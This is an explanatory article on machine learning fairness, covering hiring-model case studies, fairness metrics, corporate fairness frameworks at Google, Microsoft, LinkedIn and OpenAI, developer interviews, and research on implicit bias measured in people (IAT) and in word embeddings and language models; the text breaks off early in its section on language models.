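# What AI developers mean by machine learning fairness, and the disputes over it

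## Background: how a model learns from human decisions

Machine learning fairness (ML fairness) is AI developers' term for work that aims to stop automated systems from treating or depicting groups of people unfairly. In machine learning, developers fit a program to a large set of recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and they call the fitted program a model. When the examples record human decisions, such as whom a company hired, the model picks up whatever patterns those decisions contain. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) explain in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that a learning algorithm has no general way to distinguish knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from stereotypes, such as the idea that girls like pink.

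### One hiring screen from start to finish

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a résumé-screening model from a large American company's records of 88,666 job applications. The applications dated from January 2016 to April 2019 and were for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters read what applicants had submitted online and rejected 95% of them without meeting them. The rest went on to a first interview, and about one in ten of those interviews led to a hire.

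One argument for automating that first cut is that it reduces the role of luck. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) points out that an applicant's chances can depend on which recruiter reads the résumé, whereas a model can draw on the judgement of many recruiters. Among recruiters at this company handling comparable jobs, one at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. But the recruiters' combined judgement also includes their habits. If a company has mostly hired men, its records will show that pattern, and a model will probably learn it.

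The screening model uses a table in which each row is an applicant and each column is a feature, meaning one recorded fact. Li and colleagues had columns for degrees, field of study, work history, referrals, the type of job, and self-reported race and gender. The table leaves out some details that a recruiter sees. For example, it records the rank of an applicant's college but not whether the college was Michigan or Wisconsin.

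One more column holds the label, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. Barocas and colleagues consider the choice of label especially delicate, because any flaw in it is certain to reach the predictions. If a developer used recruiters' decisions about whom to interview as the label, the model would learn to imitate recruiters. If the label were "hired", with a "no" for everyone who never got an interview, the developer would be treating each rejection as proof that the applicant was weak. Both options confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision, so Li and colleagues trained only on applicants who had been interviewed and used "hired" as the label. That label still reflects human judgement, because a hiring team voted on each offer.

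Training turns the table into a formula. The researchers used logistic regression, an old and fairly simple method. Each feature x gets a weight b, and the model adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

It then converts the total into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The computer searches for the weights that make the recorded hires and non-hires most probable, with a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to zero and helps keep coincidences out. If a master's degree had a weight of 0.7, holding one would roughly double an applicant's odds of being hired. The computer derives this weight from past hiring decisions, without anyone deciding what the degree is worth.

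The formula gives each new applicant a score, here the estimated chance that an interview would lead to a hire. Someone then has to choose a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. Li and colleagues trained their model on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had it pick 2,275 people from the next batch of 39,947, the same number the recruiters had interviewed. Given one interviewed applicant who got the job and one who did not, the model ranked the successful one higher only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

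### Right and wrong predictions

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and 100 of them would get it if interviewed. A screen selects 150. In the usual vocabulary, "positive" means the screen selects someone, and "true" or "false" means the prediction was right or wrong.

| | Would get the job | Would not get the job |
|---|---|---|
| Screen selects | 60 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Screen rejects | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

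The true positive rate is the share of suitable people whom the screen selects, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it selects, 90 out of 900, or 10%. Of the 150 people it selects, 40% are suitable. Its overall accuracy is 87%, lower than the 90% that a screen rejecting everybody would score. Lowering the cut-off would select some of the 40 suitable people it missed, but it would also lead to more interviews with unsuitable people. The two kinds of error affect different people, since a false positive takes up an interviewer's time and a false negative denies a suitable applicant the chance of a job.

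The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here the 10% of applicants who would get the job. Base rates can differ between groups. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of applications and under 5% of hires, so their recorded hiring rate was less than half the overall rate. The table cannot show how much of that gap came from each of three possible causes: qualifications, decisions by recruiters or interviewers, and people declining offers.

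A company also can't observe its false negatives, the rejected applicants who would have done well, because it records outcomes only for the people it interviews. Li and colleagues therefore had to estimate outcomes for applicants whom the model picked but recruiters had rejected, using interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if recruiters were not acting on information missing from the data. The researchers had some evidence that they were not, since applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones.

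By those estimates, 32% of the model's picks would have been hired, against 10% of the recruiters' picks. But only 4.2% of the model's picks were Black or Hispanic, against 9.4% of the recruiters'. The researchers then kept the same files and label but added a bonus to the scoring formula for applicants unlike those already in the data, reasoning that interviewing them would teach the company more. The Black and Hispanic share rose to 24.3%, and an estimated 27% of picks would have been hired. Hiring decisions reflect the company's own standards, so the result shows that a model can pick applicants who meet those standards more often than the recruiters did, but not whether the standards were fair.

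### Protected attributes and proxies

Race and sex are protected attributes, meaning that law or policy restricts unequal treatment based on them. Barocas and colleagues list religion, disability and place of birth among the others in United States law. Deleting the columns that record protected attributes before training seldom achieves much, because other columns reveal the same information. Data that reveals a protected attribute indirectly is called a proxy. Google's glossary of fairness terms gives the example of a postal code, which can stand in for race.

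Some proxies are easy to spot. Li and colleagues mention a screening tool at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in captain of a women's crew team. They also mention an audit of another screening tool, which found that the strongest points in an applicant's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

Deleting proxies one by one has two problems. First, a visit to the website Pinterest is very weak evidence that someone is a woman, but a browsing history holds hundreds of such clues, and together they can identify sex quite accurately. Second, some proxies are relevant to the job. Barocas and colleagues give the example of the age at which a person started programming, which correlates with gender because more boys than girls start early, but also reflects experience.

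### Systems that write and draw

Some models generate text or images instead of scoring people. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first trains on an enormous body of text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, so the label is whatever the writer put next. Developers then post-train the model to make it an assistant. They give it sample answers to imitate, have people or other models rate its replies, and adjust it towards the replies that rate well. An image generator trains on pictures with captions. In one common design, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, using the prompt to guide each step. A prompt like "a doctor at work" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, so the generator fills them in from the patterns in its training pictures unless its developers have intervened.

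Text and pictures don't record the world in its true proportions. Google's *A new course to teach people about fairness in machine learning* observes that people describing a photo of bananas tend not to mention that they are yellow. Ordinary facts therefore go under-recorded. Barocas and colleagues give an example from Turkish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so translation programs had to choose between them when turning Turkish sentences about occupations into English. Two things almost perfectly predicted the choice: the share of women in the occupation, and the old habit of writing "he" when the sex is unknown.

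### Three senses of "bias"

The word "bias" causes enough confusion that Barocas and colleagues try to limit how often they use it to describe social disparities. To a statistician, bias is consistent error in one direction. A shop's delivery estimates are biased in this sense if they are always a few hours too early, even if no social group is involved.

Psychologists use the word "bias" for systematic tendencies in human judgement. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) counts more than 190 of them on Wikipedia's list. These tendencies include implicit bias, an association that sways judgement without anyone stating it, and simple personal preferences. Li and colleagues quote a recruiter from a study of elite firms: "She plays squash. Anyone who plays squash I love."

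Bias can also mean unjust treatment of a group, which is what most people mean when they call an algorithm biased. Friedman and Nissenbaum separated this moral sense from the statistical one in 1996, in a paper that *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) takes as its starting point. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, draw a similar three-way division and caution that unequal treatment need not be unfair. A hospital, for example, should give more care to sicker patients, even though this treats people unequally.

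A hiring screen can have any one of these biases without the others. For example, a screen that overstates every applicant's chance of being hired by five percentage points is statistically biased. But if the number of interview slots is fixed, no group loses anything, because the ranking doesn't change and the same people get interviews.

Suppose managers at the company held women to a higher standard for years, and the model's predictions of the managers' decisions are not systematically too high or too low for women or men. The model then gives women lower scores than equally able men, which is unjust, even though a statistician would find nothing to correct. This happens even though the formula is not affected by fatigue or favoritism. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) draws on a distinction by Danks and London to make the general point that data can represent a population faithfully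 and still lead to morally biased decisions, because the data contain past inequalities.

A screen trained on the choices of the recruiter who favored the squash player would copy that quirk by giving squash a positive weight. If squash were equally popular in every protected group, this would leave no group worse off, and the scores could still match the recruiter's choices on average. In practice, squash, like lacrosse, is probably associated with money and schooling, so the quirk would eventually put some groups at a disadvantage.

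### How the phrase "ML fairness" came into use

Arguments about fair statistics are older than machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers debated how to measure unfairness in tests for more than a decade, but had largely given up by the end of the 1970s without agreeing on a definition. Barocas and colleagues date the modern research to around 2008, when papers on group disparities in automated classification began to appear regularly, mostly from data-mining researchers in Europe. A research community formed around a 2014 workshop called FAT/ML, for fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Research grew sharply after 2016, the year the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias. The field's own annual conference, now known as FAccT, began in February 2018.

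Companies took up the subject at about the same time. Google published its seven AI Principles in June 2018, and the second was "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias." Google's explanation of the principle mentions race, gender and nationality. It also mentions income and political belief, which are not among the categories that Barocas and colleagues list from American law. Google concedes that telling fair biases from unfair ones "is not always simple".

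That October the company added a 60-minute lesson on fairness to its free Machine Learning Crash Course, and credited it to its engineering education and "ML fairness" teams. *Introduction to Fairness in Machine Learning* (Zaldivar, 2018) presented the lesson to outside developers as a way to act on the principle. The lesson taught them to look for human biases in data before training, and then to check a model's predictions for each group as well as overall. In launch material quoted by 9to5Google, the company expressed hope that AI could be fairer than human judgement and acknowledged that there was "no standard definition of fairness". In the current version, Google warns developers about their own biases as well as those in the data. In one example, two people building a résumé-screening tool rate applicants from their own computer-science academy more highly.

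"ML fairness" came to name both a research field and a programme inside Google. Internal documents leaked from Google in 2019 introduced the company's usage to a political audience. In March 2022, Wikipedia's *ML Fairness* article described the phrase only as "an initiative by Google", under a notice that the topic might not deserve an article, although the researchers' conference had met four times by then.

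## What developers mean by fairness

Google's *Fairness*, a short page from its machine learning courses, introduces fairness to developers in terms of the "disparate outcomes" that people may experience from algorithmic decisions in connection with sensitive characteristics such as race, income, sexual orientation and gender. It gives the example of a hiring algorithm that favours or disfavours names associated with one gender or ethnicity.

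If a hiring screen selects 20% of men and 10% of women, the outcomes are disparate, but the definition doesn't settle whether the gap is unfair when a larger share of the men were suitable. Google's glossary includes criteria that lead to different answers. Under demographic parity, a university must admit the same percentage of each group, even if one group is better qualified on average. The glossary contrasts this with equalized odds and equality of opportunity, which compare groups only among people with the same true outcome, such as qualified applicants.

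The choice of characteristics also matters. Google's list includes income, which lenders routinely use. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) classes annual income and credit score as legitimate information for a loan decision because they bear on the task. A bank that took Google's list literally would have to explain why it approves richer applicants more often.

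On its page, Google also cites the wider range of skin tones that people now see in Google Search and Google Photos as a real-world success. This has little to do with algorithmic decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Researchers call the two kinds of problem allocative harms, in which a system unfairly denies a group resources or opportunities, and representational harms, in which a system stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group in its output.

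### Microsoft's three goals

Microsoft (2022) set separate rules for the two harms in its *Responsible AI Standard*, a set of requirements for its product teams that it published in June 2022. The standard added a third concern, that a product may work less well for some people.

| Goal | Where it applies | What a team must set out |
|---|---|---|
| F1: similar quality of service | Systems that may work worse for some groups, if Microsoft could remedy this by building them differently | The largest acceptable gap in performance between groups, plus any minimum level for all groups |
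| F2: smaller disparities in allocation | Systems that directly affect access to finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare | The largest acceptable gap between the rates at which groups receive the resource or opportunity |
| F3: less stereotyping, demeaning and erasing | Systems that describe or depict people, cultures or society | A plan for testing the risk, with no numerical target |

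A speech recogniser that makes more errors with one accent than another falls under F1, a hiring screen under F2 and an image generator under F3. All three goals require teams to consider groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women, as well as groups defined by a single factor.

Microsoft requires each team to set its own numerical limits for service and allocation. The team also decides whether to express a limit in absolute or relative terms, and that choice can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a screening tool selects 4% of one group and 2% of another. The gap is two percentage points, so the tool would pass a limit of five points. But the second group's rate is half the first group's, so the tool would fail a rule that no group's rate may be more than 20% below another's.

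A team that exceeds its limit must reconsider its training data, features and algorithm. Microsoft warns that it is "seldom clear how to make such trade-offs" and tells teams to consult a lawyer. A gap may remain if the team documents "justifiable factors" that account for it and tells customers about the gap and the factors. For quality of service, Microsoft gives background noise and image resolution as examples of such factors. The public version contains no examples for allocation, but Microsoft says it removed internal examples from that version. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a difference in how many men and women hold the relevant degree, for example, would count as a justifiable factor.

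The rules on depictions are looser. Teams still have to test for the problem, revisit the design and inform customers, but they don't need a metric or a maximum. Microsoft recommends that teams mitigate what they can and give people a way to report problems, because it considers remedies for these harms "less advanced" than those for service or allocation. Part of the reason is probably that equal rates are an obvious baseline for measuring a gap in hiring, whereas people disagree about what mix of faces a set of pictures should contain.

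### Equal treatment by the model, equity in the product

LinkedIn divides the subject differently. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines AI fairness as the sum of "equal AI treatment" and "product equity". Engineers are responsible for equal AI treatment, which concerns whether a model's predictions are equally sound for every group. Product equity covers attempts to change outcomes, which LinkedIn treats as product decisions.

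The main reason for the split is that engineers who build a model can't be expected to understand every setting in which people will use it, so they shouldn't be the ones choosing between equal treatment and equal outcomes. LinkedIn also worries that a correction built into a model could outlast the situation that justified it, since models change and sometimes go unmonitored. Product teams can instead tell recruiters that women are underrepresented in a search, hide candidates' names and photos, or re-rank the list of candidates.

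LinkedIn tests for equal AI treatment in two ways. When a model allocates something scarce, such as a place near the top of a recruiter's search results, LinkedIn's default test is what it calls predictive parity, which means that people with the same score should go on to succeed at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. Many researchers call this calibration, and use "predictive parity" for the narrower condition that a positive prediction is right equally often in each group. When nothing scarce is at stake, as when a member browses recommended jobs, LinkedIn checks that the service meets a minimum standard for every group.

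LinkedIn found that People Also Viewed, a feature that recommends profiles similar to the one on screen, failed the scarce-opportunity test. Recommended women went on to form more connections than recommended men with similar scores, so the model was underestimating women and ranking them too low. Women made up 45.3% of the recommended members whose gender was recorded as male or female, so a lopsided dataset didn't explain the problem. An audit also found no features that the team considered unjustified. LinkedIn's rules allow engineers to use gender in a correction only as a last resort. The team concluded that this was such a case after trying a range of methods that didn't need gender when scoring members.

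Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues say their choice of predictive parity is consistent with Microsoft's Standard. An invented example shows how far that is true. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a type of job, and a model gives high scores to 200 of the men and 100 of the women. In both groups, 40% of the high scorers would get the job if interviewed, and so would 5% of the low scorers. A given score predicts the same chance of getting the job for a man as for a woman, so the model passes LinkedIn's test. But a company that interviews all the high scorers and no one else will interview 20% of the men and 10% of the women.

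Microsoft's allocation goal, F2, covers that ten-point gap. A team working under it must measure the gap, compare it with a limit and try to shrink it, even though the scores are equally reliable for both groups. The team could still meet the goal by documenting a justifiable factor. In the example, 12% of the men and 8.5% of the women would get the job, which accounts for some of the gap. LinkedIn's engineers would have no reason to change the model, because their first principle excludes interventions meant to equalise outcomes. Both policies can therefore permit the same model, but they test for different things, so passing one is not evidence of passing the other.

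LinkedIn's whole framework fits F2, Microsoft's allocation goal, better than predictive parity alone does. Microsoft judges the whole system as well as its components, so a recruiter search could meet F2 with the help of product features that LinkedIn classifies under equity. Predictive parity also fits F1 naturally, since a score that underestimates women works less well for them. But Microsoft requires a limit on the gap between groups and leaves the minimum level optional, whereas LinkedIn's service standard compares each group with a minimum. Job recommendations that were adequate for women and excellent for men could therefore pass at LinkedIn and fail at Microsoft.

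Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues at LinkedIn explain predictive parity as giving similar scores to equally qualified candidates, but the example also shows that their formula doesn't guarantee this. Of the 120 men who would get the job, 80 (67%) have high scores, compared with only 40 of the 85 women who would get it (47%). The formula compares the outcomes of men and women who have the same score. Comparing the scores of equally qualified people, as the verbal explanation describes, is closer to equalized odds.

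LinkedIn concedes that its default can preserve the status quo. If members of some group have seldom used the site, the model has little evidence of their success and gives them low scores, even those who are highly qualified. The proposed remedy is part of product equity. LinkedIn might, for instance, keep predictive parity in 95% of sessions and use the other 5% to show people who may be qualified but about whom it has too little data. It would then use what it learns in later training. Li and colleagues applied the same idea when they added a bonus to their hiring model for applicants unlike those already in the data.

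All of these tests require knowing which group each person belongs to. By 2023, more than 10 million LinkedIn members had volunteered some information about their identity, but the company still lacked it for many others. Engineers can check a model without seeing this data by sending its predictions to a separate system that holds the data and returns only the results.

Other large companies have chosen different tests. According to the LinkedIn team, Meta also builds on predictive parity but focuses on cases near the cutoff between a yes and a no, while Google researchers proposed a method in 2019 that aims to close gaps in false positive rates. The same model could therefore count as fair at one of these companies and unfair at another.

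### Fairness to the person using a chatbot

All these tests suit systems that score or rank people, but a chatbot mostly serves the person typing. In October 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed a definition of fairness for that situation in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They asked whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on who they appear to be, as suggested by their names. ChatGPT may learn a user's name from the conversation or keep it in its memory.

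The researchers gave the model the same request under different names, some more common among women or men and some associated with Black, Asian, Hispanic or white Americans, and compared the replies. In one example, when asked for simple projects for "ECE", the model suggested early childhood education projects under a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects under a man's. To cover many real requests without having people read private chats, they used another language model to judge whether differences between replies reflected a harmful stereotype.

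Reply quality did not differ overall between the groups of names. Where a name changed the reply, fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, produced the most harmful stereotypes. The judging model's ratings matched those of human raters over 90% of the time on gender but less often on race and ethnicity, so those results are less certain. The study covered English-language chats and names common in the United States.

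This method quantifies stereotyping, which Microsoft's F3 does not require. It can do so without anyone having to agree on the right mix of people in a story or picture, because it compares two replies to the same request. But it misses any stereotype that every user receives. If ChatGPT made every nurse a woman, whatever the user's name, the test would find no difference.

In October 2025 OpenAI published a separate evaluation of political bias, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. This time it varied the political slant of the question instead of the identity of the person asking. Google's 2018 principles specifically mentioned political belief, but Microsoft's three goals and LinkedIn's framework do not.

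### What Google and Microsoft say in 2026

Google revised its AI Principles in February 2025 and no longer has a separate principle about bias. *Our AI Principles* now lists three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under the second, Google commits to design, testing, monitoring and safeguards that "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes and avoid unfair bias". *Google AI Principles*, a record kept by the policy-monitoring service ConductAtlas, shows the same clause in place on 24 September 2026.

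In 2018 Google listed the characteristics it had in mind. The current principles contain no such list and don't explain what makes a bias unfair, so the course and the glossary are more informative about what the company means. Google's public reporting has also moved towards other risks. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information as key areas for its content policies, and most of its discussion of risk covers cybersecurity, software agents and severe misuse. Google may well test for unfair bias without reporting it there, but the report contains no results for readers to check.

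Microsoft rewrote its Standard in 2026. Its post announcing the change, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), describes core requirements that always apply and further requirements for particular scenarios, such as systems with strong cyber capabilities. The post doesn't mention fairness, and the three goals from 2022 may not have survived in their old wording. Fairness is still one of the company's six AI principles, according to the web page for its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

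The concerns behind the old goals still appear in Microsoft's practice. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that a system that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities must go through a special review. The company carried out more than 450 of these "Sensitive Use" reviews in the year to June 2026, though that total also includes reviews of systems that could injure people or restrict human rights. It has also added tests of "fair representation of people" to its internal benchmarks. But Microsoft's list of the main risks that its teams identified for its image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 names explicit violence, nudity and child safety, and omits stereotyping, the chief concern of F3.

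Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these companies is making progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist. It adds that improving one aspect of responsible AI can damage another, as when privacy measures reduce fairness.

### What the people who build the systems say

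To find out how developers understand fairness, Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people who work on AI software and whose projects spanned 23 countries. Participants initially confused fairness with accuracy and were unsure what it meant or how to measure it. As they talked, they brought up data quality, sensitive attributes and ethical responsibility.

Fairness is different from accuracy, and a model's overall accuracy can hide the problems that fairness tests are meant to find. Suppose a model is right for 95% of a group of 900 people and for 60% of a group of 100. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but it is wrong for 40% of the smaller group.

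The participants' remedies were mostly changes to data, such as cleaning it, balancing it between groups or adding to it. They applied these inconsistently and often didn't document what fairness required of a project. Model performance, deadlines and unfinished features also tended to take priority over fairness. Unclear instructions make this worse. Boufaied and colleagues cite a sample requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A developer can't tell from this how to test the system, or even whether it may take income into account.

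The study interviewed 26 people across 23 countries, roughly one per country, so it can't show how countries differ or what share of all developers mistake fairness for accuracy. Interviews also record only what people say about their work. The researchers would have needed the systems themselves to check how fair the results were. The finding that fairness gives way to deadlines is better supported, because Boufaied and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found the same thing.

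In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed a narrower group: 11 engineers and researchers who build recommender systems, the programs that choose which products, posts or videos to show someone. They worked at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviewers asked about ordinary projects before raising fairness, to see whether it came up unprompted.

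These practitioners had trouble saying what fairness would mean for their products, because a recommender serves at least two sets of people. Viewers might want recommendations that are equally accurate for every group, while video creators might want an equal chance of being seen. Showing more work by creators from a neglected group could give some viewers videos they find less interesting. LinkedIn's separate tests for members who browse and members who appear in the results are one response to this conflict, though they don't settle whose interests should come first. A recommender's effects also change over time, since it learns from clicks that its earlier recommendations helped to produce.

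Practitioners inside the companies lacked time for fairness work, and they shared no vocabulary with the legal, data and fairness teams they needed to consult.

The interviews took place over three weeks in 2022, so they can't show how the same companies work now that many of their products include chatbots and image generators. Yan and colleagues found participants through social media, their own contacts and referrals from other participants. People recruited this way may care more about fairness than their colleagues do, so the interviews may overstate how much attention it usually gets. The sample also left out the lawyers and fairness specialists on the other side of those conversations, who might have explained the teams' misunderstandings differently.

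## Implicit bias in people and in models

When developers try to make a system fair by cleaning human bias out of its data, their reasoning has five steps:

1. People hold implicit biases about social groups, which sway their judgement.
2. These biases leave traces in what people write and in the decisions they record.
3. Models learn the traces.
4. The traces cause unfair outputs.
5. Removing the traces makes the system fair.

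There is good evidence that models learn human associations, and much less that removing those associations makes a system fair.

### What the Implicit Association Test measures

Psychologists usually measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In a race IAT, faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts them as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one round, white faces and pleasant words share a key, while Black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairing switches, and Black faces share a key with pleasant words. As *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* explains, researchers treat the difference in speed between the two pairings as a sign of anti-Black bias.

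The usual score, called D, is the difference between a participant's average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of that participant's times. Suppose someone averages 700 milliseconds when white faces are paired with pleasant words and 800 when Black faces are, with a standard deviation of 250. The score is 100 / 250, or 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting high scores just because their responses are slow and erratic.

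Groups of participants, including people who say they believe in equality, reliably show such differences, but individual scores are less dependable. According to *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, the same person can get quite different results on different occasions, so the test is unsuitable for labelling anyone as implicitly racist or sexist. Scores also partly reflect skills unrelated to race, such as how easily someone switches between tasks.

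### Whether scores predict behaviour

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, pooled 122 research reports. Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and bodily responses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's own statements of their attitudes had a stronger correlation overall, at 0.361. For behaviour between Black and white people, however, the IAT had the stronger correlation, at 0.236 compared with 0.117.

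Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the research on race and ethnicity again in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013) and reached a different conclusion. In studies of Black and white people, they found an average correlation of 0.148 between IAT scores and outcomes. They judged the IAT a poor predictor of every kind of outcome except brain activity, and no better than simple questionnaires.

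Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, attributed most of the gap between the two reviews to their rules for including results. Oswald and colleagues had counted any outcome that arguably measured discrimination, including 33 correlations that concerned only how participants treated or judged white people. Under the 2009 rules, the average correlation from Oswald's data rose to 0.204. But favouring white people is also a way to discriminate, and Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek accepted that the broader rule was reasonable.

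All these correlations are small. If scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.236 means that someone with an above-average IAT score has about a 58% chance of discriminating more than average. At 0.148 the chance is about 55%, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that effects of this size still matter, because a slight bias can affect many people at once or the same person many times. Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the effects' significance for society was unknown.

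Later estimates are lower. Replication Index, a blog critical of the IAT, gives the average from a 2019 review as 0.097. A 2023 study, *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, found an average of 0.079 across 250 outcomes, but it covered attitudes to older and disabled people, among others, so it isn't a direct update of the figures for race. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) finds no evidence that the test measures anything distinct from the attitudes people report. IAT scores did help predict white Americans' support for a Black woman suing over hair discrimination in the studies in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, even after the researchers accounted for the attitudes participants reported. But *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, a journal editorial,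 concludes that the IAT generally adds a negligible amount to what questionnaires predict.

If implicit bias causes discrimination, reducing it should change how people act. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants to test this. The most effective procedures, such as teaching people new associations or giving them a goal of avoiding bias, changed scores on implicit tests by less than 0.3 standard deviations on average. Effects on behaviour were mostly trivial, and changes in the scores did not explain them. Procedures that made participants feel threatened had the largest effect on behaviour, about 0.39 standard deviations, but barely changed the implicit scores.

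This doesn't prove that implicit bias has no effect on conduct. Only 63 samples had the data needed to check whether changed scores led to changed behaviour, and most studies lasted a single session. Forscher and colleagues acknowledge that measurement problems could have hidden a real link. The result is unlikely to stem from hostility to the IAT, because one of the researchers, Nosek, helped write the 2015 defence of the test.

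The dispute weakens the case for using the IAT to identify people who discriminate more than it weakens the idea that human bias gets into data. A correlation between IAT scores and behavior depends on differences between people. If every recruiter at a company were equally biased, IAT scores couldn't predict which of them would discriminate, but their shared bias would still affect the company's records.

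Field experiments also provide evidence of discrimination without using the IAT. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported answering 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, varying only the applicants' names. Applicants with typically white names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. The experiment doesn't show whether employers acted on implicit bias, open prejudice or assumptions about applicants' backgrounds, but a model trained on their decisions would learn the gap whatever its cause.

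### The same associations in text

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that implicit biases are associations people learn from regularities in their environment, not products of deep-seated prejudice. If so, a program that learns from text should pick up similar associations. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017).

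They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers. A program called GloVe set the numbers by counting which words appeared near each other in 840 billion words of web text, so words used in similar contexts got similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by treating them as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

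The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses these cosines in place of reaction times. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w first gets its own score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size is then:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s across X and Y)

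In this invented example, X consists of "engineer" and "programmer", Y consists of "librarian" and "nurse", A is a set of male words, and B is a set of female words.

| Target word | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| programmer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| librarian | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

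The averages are 0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y, and the standard deviation is 0.129, so d = 0.20 / 0.129, or about 1.55. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more is large. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reassign the target words to X and Y and count how often the difference is bigger. Four words, two on each side, allow only six splits, too few to rule out chance, but eight words on each side allow 12,870.

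Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychology studies and reproduced every IAT result they tried. These are five of them:

| Association | IAT effect size (people) | WEAT effect size (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
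| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths with male words, arts with female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns are on different scales, because one describes people's reaction times and the other describes words. The 1.81 for careers therefore doesn't mean the text was more than twice as sexist as the participants.

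A large d can also come from tiny differences. If every s in the worked example were a tenth as big, the standard deviation would be too, and d would still be 1.55. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) cautions that an effect might be an artefact of how the words' numbers are distributed. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 mathematical proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

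The method also doesn't show where an association came from. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the method mixes implicit bias with prejudice that people express openly. Associations in text can also reflect facts. Caliskan and colleagues measured how closely 50 occupation words were associated with women, and the results correlated at 0.90 with women's share of those jobs in the United States. A model that links "nurse" with women may have learned a stereotype, an employment statistic or both, and someone cleaning the data would have to decide how much of the link to remove.

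### Language models that pass explicit tests

Post-training changes what language models say about social groups when someone asks directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. One set of questions didn't contain enough information to support an answer, so any guess would have to rely on a stereotype. GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

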